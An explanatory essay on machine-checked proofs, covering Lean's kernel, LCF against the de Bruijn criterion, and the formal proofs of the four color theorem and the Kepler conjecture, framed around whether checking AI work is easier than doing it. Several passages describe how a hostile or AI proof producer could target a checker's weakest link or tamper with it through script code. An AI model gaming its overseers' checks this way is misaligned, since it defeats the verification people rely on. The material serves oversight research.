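# Machine-checked mathematical proofs as the limiting case of easy verification

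## What a machine-checked proof is and three senses in which checking can be easy

A machine-checked proof is a mathematical proof written in a formal language, in enough detail for a computer program to confirm every step. People write these proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks whether a proof establishes the stated theorem. The Dutch mathematician N. G. de Bruijn designed the first such program for general mathematics, Automath, in 1968. The main systems today include Lean, Rocq (formerly Coq), Isabelle and HOL Light. Engineers use them to prove that chips and programs meet their specifications, and mathematicians use them to check whether a proof is correct when reading it would take too long or leave too much doubt.

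The subject also matters to people who plan to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves. Many of their plans assume that judging work is easier than doing it, so that a weaker party can keep a stronger one honest by inspecting its work. Formal proof is the clearest case where this assumption holds. A program of a few thousand lines, with no mathematical insight, can check a proof that no mathematician could have found. How much this shows about other kinds of work is disputed, with the alignment researchers Paul Christiano and John Wentworth on opposite sides. The dispute is hard to judge without knowing exactly what the program checks and what it leaves to somebody else.

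### One small proof, from statement to acceptance

An early example in *Theorem Proving in Lean 4*, Lean's introductory textbook, is the claim that if p and q are both true, then q and p are both true. It is small enough to follow in every detail.

In programming, a type is a kind of data. For example, 3 has the type "natural number", and a function that turns numbers into text has the type "number → text". Lean treats a proposition as a type whose members are its proofs, so `t : p` means "t is a proof of p", just as `3 : Nat` means "3 is a natural number". An implication is a function type, because a proof of "p implies q" is a function that turns any proof of p into a proof of q. The textbook suggests that readers who find this odd regard it as a coding trick that gives every false proposition an empty type and every true one a type with a single member. Exhibiting a member then proves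 that the proposition is true.

In Lean the claim and its proof look like this:

```
theorem and_flip (p q : Prop) : p ∧ q → q ∧ p :=
  fun h => And.intro (And.right h) (And.left h)
```

The part before `:=` is the formal statement. The sign ∧ means "and", the arrow means "implies", and `Prop` is the type of all propositions. The part after `:=` is the proof, an explicit object called a proof term. It describes a function that takes h, a proof of "p and q", and joins its right half, which proves q, to its left half, which proves p, in that order.

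The kernel is the small part of Lean that accepts or rejects this term. Before the kernel checks it, a larger part, the elaborator, fills in what the author left out, such as the type of h. *Type Checking in Lean 4*, a guide for people who want to write their own kernel, describes the general procedure. For this theorem, the steps are as follows.

1. The kernel looks at the statement alone. It confirms that no earlier theorem has the name `and_flip`, that every variable in the statement has been introduced, and that the statement is a type at all and not, say, a number.
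2. It turns to the proof and works out what the proof proves, setting aside for now what the author claims. The proof is a function of p, q and h. For each of these the kernel checks that the declared type is legitimate, puts a placeholder of that type in its place, and moves on to the body.
3. The body applies `And.intro` to two arguments. The kernel looks up `And.intro` among the declarations it has already accepted and reads off its type: from a proof of a and a proof of b it yields a proof of "a and b". Here a is q and b is p, so the first argument has to be a proof of q.
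4. The first argument is `And.right h`. Another look-up shows that `And.right` takes a proof of "a and b" and yields a proof of b. Since h is a proof of "p and q", the result is a proof of q, as required.
5. The same routine shows that `And.left h` is a proof of p, which is what the second place requires.
6. The body therefore proves "q and p", and the whole function proves "p and q implies q and p". The kernel compares this with the statement the author wrote down. They agree, so it adds `and_flip` to its stock of accepted declarations, where later proofs can cite it by name.

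Each step in that list is a look-up, a substitution or a comparison, and none requires ingenuity. If the term had joined the two halves in their original order, the kernel would have verified it as a correct proof of "p and q implies p and q", but the comparison in step 6 would have failed because the author claimed a different theorem.

In step 6, the kernel treats two expressions as the same if they match after it has unfolded definitions and carried out computations, so 2 + 2 matches 4. A proof can therefore omit some calculations that the kernel can do, but this comparison is the only part of checking that can become slow.

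Mathematical logic explains why the routine is possible. Barendregt and Wiedijk write in *The Challenge of Computer Mathematics* that provability is undecidable, but being a proof of a given statement is decidable. This means a program can always determine whether a candidate proof proves a given statement, even though no program can determine for every statement whether a proof exists. Checking is decidable because a formal system has few rules and each applies to a few lines at a time.

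### Why nobody has to trust the search

Hardly anyone writes a long proof directly as a term. Instead, the user gives the system commands called tactics, such as "split this goal into its two halves" or "simplify", and the tactics build the term. Lean's textbook proves one small theorem with two different tactic scripts, and both produce the same term. The kernel receives only the term, so a faulty tactic either produces a good term anyway or produces a bad one that the kernel rejects. For this reason, Rocq's developers tell users that they can install complicated third-party tactics without fearing bugs in them.

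The proof-search package Aesop is an extreme case because its search code uses a data structure that Lean's logic forbids, which its programmers had to mark "unsafe". As *Type Checking in Lean 4* points out, users can still export Aesop's proofs and verify them without verifying Aesop. The same holds if a language model does the searching. Users can accept the proof term it produces without knowing whether the model reasons or guesses, or what its training rewarded.

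Running the searcher's code is risky because a Lean file is a program, and a tactic can do anything a program can, including tampering with the machine that will check the proof. Lean's developers therefore advise anyone with a proof from an untrusted party to build it inside a sandbox, export the finished term, and check the term outside. The search is harmless because only the finished term reaches the checker, and a careless setup can let more through.

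### Two ways to build a checker

Trust in the proof therefore depends on the kernel, which is itself a program and may have bugs. In *Proof Checking the Proof Checker*, a grant proposal from the late 2000s, Wiedijk estimated that ordinary production software has about two bugs per thousand lines. Designers have used two architectures to address this risk.

De Bruijn's answer was to have the system store the complete proof object, so that a separate program, short enough for a logician to read, can confirm that every step follows the rules. Barendregt and Wiedijk call this possibility the de Bruijn criterion. A reader who distrusts the original software can write their own checker, and then has to trust only that checker and the logic. Lean and Rocq work this way. *Lean4Lean* (Carneiro, 2024) describes a second complete checker for Lean 4, written in Lean itself. It rechecked the whole of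 Mathlib, Lean's large shared library of definitions and theorems, and ran between 20% and 50% slower than the official kernel.

The British computer scientist Robin Milner adopted the other design to save computer memory. His first proof checker, LCF, built at Stanford in 1972, stored its proofs as data structures on a laboratory computer that could address little more than a megabyte, shared among dozens of researchers. For its successor, at Edinburgh, Milner decided to keep the theorems and throw away the proofs. Gordon, in *From LCF to HOL*, compares this to a lecturer erasing the earlier parts of a proof from a small blackboard to make room for the later ones.

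Throwing proofs away is safe only if a program can't create a theorem without proving it. Milner ensured this with ML, a programming language he and his assistants designed for the purpose. In ML a programmer can declare an abstract type, a kind of data that the rest of the program can create only through a fixed set of functions. Milner made theorems an abstract type, with the logic's rules of inference as its functions. One of these, CONJ, corresponds to `And.intro`. *Computational Logic* (Paulson, 2017) explains that CONJ takes a theorem φ and a theorem ψ and makes the theorem "φ and ψ". Code that would create a theorem any other way does not compile.

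The little theorem from Lean is proved differently in such a system. The user's program starts with the trivial theorem "assuming p and q, p and q". One rule extracts "assuming p and q, q" from it, another extracts "assuming p and q, p", CONJ joins the two, and a last rule turns the assumption into the first half of an implication. Only the theorem remains in memory, with no proof term to print, send or recheck.

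That is the trade-off. An LCF system needs less memory and can have a very small core. Wiedijk counted about 700 lines for the kernel of HOL Light, an LCF system, 5,000 for Isabelle and 14,000 for Coq. But Paulson (2022), in *The de Bruijn criterion vs the LCF architecture*, who has worked on LCF systems since the early 1980s, concedes that a sceptic has to trust the kernel, since the system delivers no certificate that anyone could check independently. Memory has not stopped mattering either: proofs, Paulson remarks, have grown as fast as computers have. (The terminology is slippery here. Wiedijk credits HOL Light with meeting the de Bruijn criterion because its kernel is small, while Paulson reserves the term for systems that store their proofs. Paulson's usage is the more useful one, since it marks a real difference.)

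In *What is a formal proof?*, Bauer (2016) argues that a stored proof object is worth less than its advocates think. The files that Coq stores leave out large stretches of equational reasoning, which the checker reconstructs as it runs, so they are closer to instructions for rebuilding a proof than to the proof itself. Almost nobody exchanges these files; people download the scripts and run them again. Bauer thinks a second, independently written kernel adds confidence but a stored derivation does not. Replying under the post, Günter Rote defended the older ideal that a proof is fine if a simple verifier accepts it, however buggy the system that found it.

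Bauer seems right when the parties are colleagues, since two kernels running the same script give about as much assurance as one kernel and one rechecker. But Bauer makes an exception for adversaries, which is the case that matters for supervising AI. Checking a script from a hostile party requires running that party's code, while checking a proof object only requires reading data.

### Whether it is a theorem, and which theorem it is

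Everything so far concerns whether a proof is correct. In *How to Believe a Machine-Checked Proof*, Pollack (1997) separated this from a second question that people tend to overlook, which is what the proof proves. Suppose someone hands over computer files that they say contain a machine-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. The recipient first has to ask "Is it a theorem?", meaning whether the files hold a valid derivation in the stated logic, which a machine can check. The recipient also has to ask "What theorem is it?", meaning whether the formula at the end of the derivation means what mathematicians mean by Fermat's Last Theorem. A machine cannot answer this second question, because the meaning in people's heads is not a formal object.

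The two can differ even in `and_flip`. Suppose someone had redefined ∧ to mean "or" earlier in the file. The line `p ∧ q → q ∧ p` would look the same and would still be provable, since "p or q" implies "q or p". It would need a different proof term, which the kernel would correctly accept. A reader would have to check the definition of ∧ to learn which fact the file establishes.

Pollack was not very worried about the second question. The reader can skip the proof, however long, and all its lemmas, and read only the formal statement, any outstanding assumptions, and the definitions the statement uses directly or indirectly. For Fermat's Last Theorem, those definitions cover only natural numbers, addition and powers. Pollack argued that this reading is no harder than understanding what a theorem says, which is also part of believing an ordinary proof. Shared libraries would help further, because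 a community that keeps using the same definitions finds out whether they are right.

This argument is persuasive for Fermat, but it depends on the list of definitions being short and familiar, which a proof assistant can't guarantee. Paulson says the most important worry that remains once a proof has passed every check is that the definitions and statements may be wrong, because "if they are wrong, the proofs mean nothing". The worry is smaller in pure mathematics, where the definitions usually exist already, and larger when someone formalises a piece of the real world. Paulson's remedy is to write proofs that people can read, because a wrong definition is often noticeable when the steps of the proof don't go as expected. This is sensible, but it doesn't help when a proof is too long for anyone to read.

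Nearly thirty years later, Lean's developers make the same distinction in their manual. They write that the software can confirm that a formal statement has a valid proof but cannot determine whether that statement is the one the user had in mind.

### Three readings of "checking is easy"

When people cite formal proof as evidence that checking is easier than doing, they may mean any of three things.

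Checking can be easy in the sense that it takes less time, money or computation than producing the work. A case meets this test if the total the judge spends on reaching a verdict, including any human reading, is clearly less than the total the producer spent.

On the capability reading, a judge can check work it could not have produced. To test this, we give the judge the task alone, then ask it to sort other people's good and bad attempts. The case passes if the judge fails at the task but sorts the attempts correctly. The judge must be limited to a realistic amount of time, because anyone who can check proofs could, with unlimited time, find a proof of any provable statement by going through all possible texts in order of length and checking each one.

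The reliability reading is the claim that the judge's verdicts are rarely wrong, even when the producer is trying to get bad work accepted. Testing this requires having a skilled and motivated adversary submit bad work and counting how often the judge accepts it. A good record against honest mistakes is some evidence of reliability, but it is not enough, because honest mistakes are not aimed at the judge's weaknesses.

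A bowl of soup shows how a check can be easy in some of the three senses but not others. A diner who cannot cook can still tell good soup from bad with one spoonful, so tasting takes little effort and doesn't require the ability to make the soup. But it is unreliable if the cook has used stock that is going off and added enough pepper to hide it. A laboratory technician could culture a sample and find the bacteria without knowing how to cook, but the test takes days and costs more than the soup. A fellow cook who spends five minutes in the kitchen might well find the old stock despite the pepper, but only because she could have made the soup herself.

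Formal proof stands out because it appears to pass all three tests on Pollack's first question. The capability result is especially strong because a kernel with no search procedure or mathematical strategy can sort valid proofs from invalid ones at any level of difficulty.

Machine-checked proofs take little effort to check, with two qualifications. First, the author has to do extra work beforehand so that the checker can be a simple program. In 2005 Barendregt and Wiedijk estimated that formalising one page of an undergraduate textbook took a working week, ten times as long as the half day needed to write a good informal version. Automation has changed that figure since then, but the author still does the extra work. Second, a valid proof can take far too long to check. Pollack's example uses the Ackermann function, which grows so fast that no computer could write out its value at 100. If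 a proof that this number minus itself is zero requires the kernel to compute both sides, the check will never finish. If the proof instead cites the general fact that n − n = 0, the check is almost instant. Checking is therefore quick only when the proof is well made, and a judge who wants quick checks has to set a time limit and reject any proof that exceeds it.

Reliability depends on the kernel being short and on many people having tried to break it. Even so, kernels have had faults that let false statements through. The kernel's length matters relative to the length of the proofs it checks. Pollack reports a remark by J Moore, one of the creators of the prover NQTHM, that for years anyone who wanted to believe everything NQTHM had checked would have done better to read all the proofs, because they were shorter than the program.

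None of this carries over automatically to the second question, which a person has to judge by reading definitions. The effort this takes depends on how many definitions there are. The reader also has to understand the field, perhaps almost as well as the people who work in it. Nobody has a routine for reading definitions that is comparable to a kernel's routine for checking proofs.

### The chain behind "this theorem is proved"

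When somebody announces that a computer has verified a theorem, three separate things have to be true for the announcement to hold.

The formal statement, with every definition it rests on, has to express what people mean by the theorem. This is Pollack's second question.

The file has to prove exactly that statement, with no gaps and no extra assumptions. Lean lets an author write `sorry` in place of a missing proof, which is useful in a draft but leaves a finished result unproved. It also lets an author declare new axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. Lean's textbook gives an example in which an axiom that a false proposition holds leads to a one-line proof that 1 = 0. The command `#print axioms` lists the axioms a theorem depends on. The list should contain at most three standard axioms. Roughly, they let mathematicians treat two propositions as equal when each implies the other,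 treat related objects as equal when forming a quotient, and pick a member from any nonempty collection.

The checker and the axioms have to be sound, meaning that nothing false gets through. This requires a consistent logic, a kernel that implements the logic correctly, and a compiler, operating system and processor that run the kernel correctly. Gödel's second incompleteness theorem rules out proving the logic's consistency inside the system. Wiedijk explains that the most anyone can prove there is that if the logic is consistent, the program never accepts a proof of a falsehood. Pollack thought it unlikely that a fault in the computing platform would make a checker accept a bad proof, and "incredible" that independent platforms would accept the same bad proof by accident. A mistake in the checking program itself is the more likely danger, since it is present on every machine that runs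 the program.

The trusted base is everything that must be correct across the three links. Lean's developers have tried to shrink it with a tool named comparator, meant for cases where the author of a proof may be hostile. A trusted person writes a challenge file that contains the statement without a proof, and the untrusted party submits a solution. The tool then checks that the two statements match, including every definition they use, that the proof relies only on permitted axioms, and that the configured kernels accept it. As of December 2026, five kernels ship with Lean, including Carneiro's. The developers say a user must still trust that the logic is sound, that the code connecting the tool's parts works, that the sandbox is secure, that no bug is common to every kernel, that the tool is used correctly, and that the challenge file contains no human error. Only the last of these concerns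 whether the statement means what was intended, and adding kernels does not reduce that risk.

A simple inequality shows how the links combine. Write A for the event that the formal statement fails to express what people meant, B for the event that the file fails to prove the statement, and C for the event that the checker or the axioms are unsound in a way that affects this proof. If none of the three occurs, the announcement is true. So the announcement can be false only if at least one of them occurs, and

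P(error) ≤ P(A) + P(B) + P(C).

The sum may overstate the risk, because it counts twice any case in which two links fail. It never understates the risk, whether or not the failures are independent.

Suppose, for illustration, that the statement has a 1% chance of being subtly wrong, the file a 0.1% chance of containing a gap, and the checker a 0.0001% chance of accepting an invalid proof. The chance of error is then at most about 1.1%, and most of that comes from the statement. A perfect checker would lower the bound by only 0.0001 percentage points, while a second careful reader who halved the risk in the statement would lower it by 0.5. Every theorem checked by a kernel also tests that kernel, so its users share the work of finding its faults, but a new statement with new definitions has had no such testing.

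Extra checkers lower P(C), but by less than multiplication would suggest. If each of two kernels has a one-in-a-million chance of accepting a given bad proof, the chance that both accept it is one in a trillion only if their faults are independent. Two kernels that implement the same logic from the same description may well share a fault because their developers misunderstood something in the same way. *Type Checking in Lean 4* represents the checkers as overlapping circles, and anyone who runs several is trusting the region where all of them overlap.

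The bound is more useful for comparing links than for producing a figure. Pollack doubted that anyone could usefully analyse the probability of error from software bugs in large calculations, and nobody has measured P(A) either. The probabilities also depend on who produces the proof. An honest author's mistakes fall more or less at random along the chain, but a producer that wants a bad result accepted will target the weakest link, so a failure rate measured on honest work may be far too low for such a producer. In their manual, Lean's developers distinguish honest proof attempts from malicious ones, which need the full set of precautions, and they class unreviewed AI-generated proofs with the malicious ones.

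## The four color theorem and the Kepler conjecture

The four color theorem, about coloring maps, and the Kepler conjecture, about stacking balls, both have proofs that depend on computer programs no referee could check. Doubts about each proof lasted for years, until a team rebuilt it inside a proof assistant. The projects finished in 2005 and 2014, before AI systems could write such proofs, so they show how much work machine checking takes when people do all the formalizing themselves.

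### Kempe's mistake and its repair

The four color theorem states that any flat map can be colored with at most four colors so that regions sharing a border have different colors. Francis Guthrie noticed the pattern in 1852 while coloring the counties of England, as Thomas recounts in *An Update on the Four-Color Theorem*. Alfred Kempe announced a proof in 1879, but nobody noticed that it was wrong for about ten years. In *Formal Proof*, Gonthier (2008) presents the modern proof as a repair of Kempe's, which helps show what the computer contributes.

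Suppose some map needs five colors, and take one with as few regions as possible, so that four colors are enough for every smaller map. After some tidying, we can assume that exactly three borders meet at every corner. Write N for the number of corners, E for the number of borders and F for the number of regions, counting the outside as a region. Each border has two ends and each corner joins three borders, so 3N = 2E. Euler's formula for maps, N − E + F = 2, then gives E = 3F − 6. Since each border belongs to two regions, the average number of sides per region is

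2E/F = 6 − 12/F,

which is less than 6. Some region therefore has at most five sides.

Kempe went through the possibilities. If the region is a triangle, erasing one of its borders gives a smaller map, so that map has a four-coloring. The triangle's three neighbors use at most three of the colors, which leaves one for the triangle. Similar arguments work for regions with two or four sides. A pentagon is harder, because its five neighbors can use all four colors. Kempe tried to free a color by swapping two colors throughout a connected group of regions and then making a second swap elsewhere, but the first swap can break up the group used in the second.

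Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken completed the repair in 1976 by replacing the pentagon with larger groups of regions, called configurations. A configuration is reducible if, like the triangle, it cannot occur in a smallest counterexample. A set of configurations is unavoidable if every map that could be a smallest counterexample contains at least one of them. An unavoidable set of reducible configurations proves the theorem, because a smallest counterexample would have to contain a configuration that cannot occur in one. Kempe's list of small regions was unavoidable, but the pentagon on it was not reducible.

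To show that a set is unavoidable, mathematicians refine the averaging argument. They assign each region a number equal to its number of sides, then move fractions of these numbers between nearby regions under fixed rules. The average stays below 6, so some region still ends up below 6. They then search every neighborhood in which this can happen and find a configuration from the set in each one.

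Checking reducibility takes more computing. For each configuration, the program considers the colorings that the surrounding ring of regions could inherit from a smaller map, and shows that color swaps can turn each one into a coloring that extends over the configuration. The number of cases reaches about 20 million for a ring of 14 regions. In 1997, Neil Robertson, Daniel Sanders, Paul Seymour and Robin Thomas published a simpler proof with a smaller set of 633 configurations, 137 of which have rings of 14 regions.

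Robertson, Sanders and colleagues explain in *Reducibility in the Four-Color Theorem* (2014) that their article gave no proofs for two of its lemmas and only asserted that a computer had verified them. They supplied the programs, but Gonthier objects that nobody could reasonably check such code by reading it. Running it again does little to help, because any programming mistake recurs on every run.

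Computer-assisted proofs of the theorem still raise this problem. *The Four Color Theorem with Linearly Many Reducible Configurations* (2026) used Google's Gemini model to compare its pseudocode with its C++ programs, and the model found a few elementary mistakes. This is useful, but it is closer to refereeing than to a kernel's check, because the model may miss an error and its review produces nothing that a second party could verify.

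### Proving a checker correct and then running it

In 2000 Gonthier tried to prove part of Robertson and colleagues' code correct in Coq, now called Rocq, and succeeded. The proof showed that the code met its specification, but not that the specification was right. Gonthier concluded that the only way to settle this was to formalize the whole theorem. In a full formalization, if the code's specification is wrong, a later step that relies on it will normally fail. People then have to judge only the final statement by reading it, because no later step relies on it.

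Gonthier could not express the reducibility checks as ordinary Coq proofs, because writing out 20 million cases for a single configuration was impractical. He instead used proof by reflection, in which the author proves once that a checking program is correct and the kernel then runs it.

A simpler example is the claim that 1,000,003 is prime. An ordinary formal proof might contain a separate argument for each possible divisor. With reflection, the author writes a function in Coq's own language that tries the divisors and returns true or false. The author then proves a theorem that, for every n, if the function returns true on n, then n is prime. To prove that 1,000,003 is prime, the author only has to cite this theorem and let the kernel compute the function's value at 1,000,003.

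For the four color theorem, the function is `check_reducible`, which takes a coded description of a configuration. The mathematical property of being reducible has the name `cfreducible`. Gonthier proved this lemma to connect them:

```
Lemma check_reducible_valid :
  forall cf : config,
    check_reducible cf = true -> cfreducible cf.
```

The proof for each of the 633 configurations then has two steps. The first applies the lemma, which leaves the goal `check_reducible cf = true`. In the second, the kernel runs the function on the left, which returns `true`. The goal is then `true = true`, which holds because everything equals itself. The kernel checks that 2 + 2 = 4 in the same way, with far less calculation. The proof term doesn't record the computation, so a proof with 20 million cases fits in a few lines.

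The lemma guarantees only that a configuration is reducible if the function returns true. If the function returned false for a reducible configuration, the worst result would be a missing proof. Gonthier could also use complicated data structures to make the function fast, because the lemma covers the optimized version and nobody has to trust the optimizations separately.

Reducibility, which referees had been unable to check, was the easiest part to formalize and took a few months of part-time work. The graph theory that mathematicians usually handle with pictures took a few years. Exact definitions also made some of the code simpler. Robertson and colleagues' search program builds a match between a configuration and part of a map and then rechecks it, relying partly on a theorem that Gonthier calls "folklore". Gonthier proved that comparing the numbers of sides along a tree of neighboring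 regions is enough.

Reflection requires a kernel that can run large programs. This is part of why Coq's kernel is so much longer than HOL Light's, which does not allow reflection. Mark Adams, who wrote a small proof checker called HOL Zero, worries in *Proof Auditing Formalised Mathematics* (2016) that very few people fully understand the core of Coq.

### About 140 lines to read

Gonthier first proved the theorem for hypermaps, which are finite structures that record how the corners, borders and regions of a map fit together. The statement was short, but to be sure that it meant what its name suggested, a reader would have had to work through about 5,000 lines of sometimes obscure combinatorics. Gonthier therefore added a second version about ordinary regions of the plane:

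```
Theorem four_color : forall m : map R,
  simple_map m -> map_colorable 4 m.
```

A reader needs about 40 lines of elementary topology and about 100 lines of axioms for the real numbers to understand this version. A map is a collection of regions of the plane that do not overlap. It is simple if each region is open (excludes its border) and connected. The closure of a region is the region together with its border. A corner is a point in the closures of at least three regions, and two regions are adjacent if their closures share a point that is not a corner.

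The definition of a corner shows why reading the definitions matters. When a pie is cut into ten slices, all the slices meet at the center. If touching at one point made two regions adjacent, the pie would need ten colors and the theorem would be false. If the definitions instead made no two regions adjacent, the theorem would be trivially true, and the kernel would still accept its proof. A reader who knows some undergraduate topology can rule out both mistakes in an afternoon or so without following any of the proof.

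### The referees of the Kepler conjecture

In 1611 Johannes Kepler claimed that no arrangement of equal balls fills space more densely than the pyramid in which grocers stack oranges. That arrangement, the face-centered cubic packing, fills π/√18 of space, or about 74%. Thomas Hales and Samuel Ferguson announced a proof in August 1998. By Adams's count, the proof had about 300 pages of text and 40,000 lines of code.

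Twelve referees took on the review. Hales recalls in *The Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2024) that it continued for years "until the referees became exhausted and quit". Adams reports that after five years they had found no error but would say only that they were "99% certain" the proof was correct. The full proof appeared in 2006, nearly eight years after submission. At the same time, the editors of the *Annals of Mathematics* announced that they might not check the computer part of such proofs line by line, and would instead look at how the authors had guarded against error.

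According to an account by Jeffrey Lagarias that Hales, Adams and colleagues quote in *A Formal Proof of the Kepler Conjecture* (2017), the referees checked many specific assertions in detail and found them essentially correct every time. This left them strongly convinced of the approach, but they could not check every step, and nobody calculated the 99% figure. Sampling is good evidence that errors are uncommon, but much weaker evidence that a proof doesn't contain a single fatal one.

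In January 2003 Hales announced Flyspeck, a project to formalize the proof. The name comes from the initials of "Formal Proof of Kepler". The project finished on August 10, 2014.

### What the Kepler proof computes

The first step cuts space into cells around the centers of the balls. This reduces a question about infinitely many balls to one about a single ball and its close neighbors. Take balls of radius 1, so that the centers of two touching balls are 2 apart, and put one ball at the origin. Each other center at a distance d between 2 and 2.52 gets a score that falls in a straight line from 1 at distance 2 to 0 at distance 2.52. The claim is that the scores never add up to more than 12:

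Σ (2.52 − d)/0.52 ≤ 12.

Twelve balls touching the central one reach this limit exactly. If an arrangement broke the limit, its pattern of neighbors could be drawn as a plane graph with a long list of special properties. Hales calls graphs with these properties tame. The proof uses three large computations to list all the tame graphs and show that no arrangement matching any of them breaks the limit.

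Gertrud Bauer and Tobias Nipkow rewrote Hales's Java program for listing the tame graphs as functions in Isabelle, proved that the functions miss no tame graph, and ran them. In the final version, the functions go through about two billion graphs in a few hours and confirm that a list of 18,762 is complete. This is also reflection, but Isabelle runs the functions outside its kernel by translating them into the programming language ML and accepting the result, so the translation and the ML system must also be trusted. The work also exposed a bug in the Java program. The bug had not affected the 1998 result, but it caused an early draft of the revised proof to omit two graphs. This matters because a missing graph is a possible counterexample that nobody has examined.

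**Linear programs.** For each graph, the conditions on distances and angles become a system of linear inequalities, and the task is to show that it has no solution. Hales and colleagues give this small example:

x − 1.42y ≤ 3.15, x + y ≤ 6, x ≥ 5, y ≥ 0.

Adding 1.42 times the second inequality to the first cancels the y terms and leaves 2.42x ≤ 11.67, so x is less than 4.83, which contradicts x ≥ 5. Finding good multipliers for a large system takes substantial work, which the project did with ordinary software whose correctness the proof does not depend on. Once the multipliers are known, HOL Light only has to multiply and add. It checked 43,078 such systems in about 15 hours, not counting the search for multipliers.

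**Nonlinear inequalities.** The proof also needs nearly a thousand inequalities in up to six variables, which the project split into more than 23,000 smaller cases. HOL Light proves them by calculating with intervals that are certain to contain the true values. For example, suppose the goal is to show that x − arctan x is positive for x between 1 and 2. Since x is at least 1 and arctan x is at most about 1.11, a crude lower bound is −0.11, which is not enough. A better bound starts from the midpoint, where the function is at least 0.517. Bounds on its first and second derivatives show that it changes by at most 0.409 from there, so it stays above 0.108. When this method is still too imprecise, an untrusted program chooses where to cut the region into smaller pieces, and a formal procedure then proves the inequality on each piece.

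This last computation took about 5,000 processor-hours, while Hales's unverified program took about 10 hours to check the inequalities. HOL Light is slower because it doesn't use the processor's floating-point arithmetic. It derives each sum and product as a small theorem from the kernel's ten rules of inference. The project accepted the delay in exchange for a kernel of only a few hundred lines.

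Formalizing the written argument took by far the most human work. Hales divided it into about 700 lemmas and offered a cash bounty for each. The resulting proof scripts run to about 450,000 lines and expand into 1.3 billion primitive inferences.

Flyspeck formalized a different proof from the one the referees had read. Hales rewrote the argument during the project, using a better way to divide space that Christian Marchal had introduced in 2007. The team also corrected hundreds of small errors, the most serious of them in the hardest part of the original text. Hales and colleagues therefore do not claim that the 1998 proof is free of error. The referees were right to be confident in the theorem, but they missed a mistake that needed a published correction.

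### The formal statement, term by term

With the usual mathematical signs in place of HOL Light's keyboard characters, the formal statement of the Kepler conjecture is:

```
∀V. Packing(V) → ∃c. ∀r ≥ 1. #(V ∩ B(r)) ≤ πr³/√18 + cr²
```

It relies on one definition made for the purpose:

```
Packing(V) means: ∀u ∈ V. ∀v ∈ V. |u − v| < 2 → u = v
```

- `∀V` means "for every V". V is a set of points in three-dimensional space, the centers of the balls. The balls themselves never appear.
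- `Packing(V)` says that two points of V less than 2 apart must be the same point, so balls of radius 1 around different points do not overlap.
- `∃c` means "there is a number c", which may be different for each packing.
- `∀r ≥ 1` means "for every r that is at least 1".
- `B(r)` is a spherical container of radius r around the origin. The sign `∩` picks out the points of V inside it, and `#` counts them. HOL Light's name for the counting function is `CARD`.
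- The right-hand side is the bound, πr³/√18 + cr².

The usual claim about density follows from the bound. Each ball has volume 4π/3 and the container has volume 4πr³/3, so the fraction of the container that the balls fill is about the number of centers divided by r³. Dividing the bound by r³ gives a density of at most π/√18 + c/r. The c/r term allows for effects at the container's edge and shrinks to zero as the container grows.

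The bound needs c because a container of radius 1 can hold one center, while π/√18 is only 0.74. The statement starts at r = 1 because a small enough container around a single center would break the bound however large c is. Every function in HOL Light returns something, so `CARD` has a value even for an infinite set, but that value doesn't matter here because a bounded container can hold only finitely many points that are all at least 2 apart.

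Hales says the team took care to keep the theory of volume out of the statement, and could have removed even π by using a cubical container. Morrison's *Kepler conjecture (optimal sphere packing in ℝ³)* states the same problem for Lean in terms of the limiting fraction of a large ball that the packing covers. This is closer to a textbook statement, but the reader also has to trust definitions of volume and of upper limits. Hales and colleagues proved an extra theorem that tests the definitions remaining in the Flyspeck statement. It confirms, for example, that `sqrt` gives a nonnegative number whose square is the original, and that `pi` agrees with a well-known series to within a stated error.

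The formal statement never mentions the face-centered cubic packing. A reader has to know, or work out, that its density is π/√18.

### Joining two proof assistants

No single run of a proof assistant proves the whole conjecture. The main HOL Light session ends with this theorem:

```
the_nonlinear_inequalities /\ import_tame_classification
  ==> the_kepler_conjecture
```

By this theorem, the Kepler conjecture holds if the nonlinear inequalities are true and the list of tame graphs is complete. Both conditions need proof elsewhere, and somebody has to check that the statements proved there are the ones this theorem assumes.

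The inequalities were spread over about 600 separate sessions of HOL Light, which does not let theorems pass between sessions, so the team built a modified version that does. For each theorem it calculates a fingerprint, a short code that depends on the statement and on every definition, type and axiom behind it. It accepts a theorem from another session only if the fingerprints match. This guards against the same word having different meanings in two sessions. It gives less protection against a dishonest contributor, who could put a fingerprint on the disk without proving anything. Anyone worried about that can rerun the calculations. A group at Radboud University did so in October 2014 and got identical results, using 9,370 processor-hours.

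The list of graphs is a bigger concern, because its proof is in Isabelle. *A revision of the proof of the Kepler conjecture* (2009) still described bringing everything into one proof assistant as a goal of the project, but this never happened. Instead, people translated the Isabelle theorem and every definition it uses into HOL Light by hand, and the HOL Light proof assumes the translated theorem. If that theorem were slightly stronger than the one proved in Isabelle, the proof of the Kepler conjecture would rest on an unproved statement. Hales calls this translation "the weakest link in the entire Flyspeck project".

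Hales and colleagues argue that the difference between the two logics is not the problem, because a tame graph has at most 15 nodes and the theorem therefore covers finitely many cases. In principle it could be written as an enormous formula using "and", "or" and "not", which would mean the same in both systems. The argument is convincing, but it doesn't show that the people translating copied every definition correctly. Experiments by Alexey Solovyev, who did most of the work on the inequalities, suggest that HOL Light could itself verify the list in about 3,000 hours, which would remove the need for the translation.

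### Adams's audit

Adams thinks someone outside the project should audit any large formal proof and assume malicious intent, because errors can be deliberate. Flyspeck had paid outside contributors for lemmas, so a contributor who knew a way around the kernel would have had a reason to use it. HOL Light scripts are ordinary OCaml programs, and some OCaml features let a script tamper with theorems. Adams demonstrates this with an extract from a Flyspeck script, changing its lemma into a false one that HOL Light still accepts.

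As with an untrusted Lean proof, the defense is to check the recorded inferences and ignore the scripts. Adams ran the scripts for the main text in a version of HOL Light that records every inference. The run took about seven hours and produced 159 megabytes of compressed files. HOL Zero then replayed these files in about six hours, and a plain copy of HOL Light replayed them in just over 30 minutes.

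HOL Zero produced exactly the same final theorem without any new axioms. Adams then read the statement of the Kepler conjecture and the definitions behind it, but not the assumptions about graphs, linear programs and inequalities. These are so large when written out in full that reviewing them "would be a mammoth task".

Hales and colleagues write that the replay in HOL Zero "effectively eliminates any risk of error in the proof". That is fair for the written argument, but the replay did not cover the three computations or the translation from Isabelle. Adams calls the audit partial and says it was not independent, since Adams had worked on Flyspeck. Other people did rerun the missing parts, and Hales says that at least three parties checked every part of the verification: the team, the computer scientist Josef Urban and an anonymous referee. But rerunning a script also repeats any trick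 it contains.

### Finding, formalizing and checking

The cost of these proofs depends on which activity one counts.

| | Four color theorem | Kepler conjecture |
|---|---|---|
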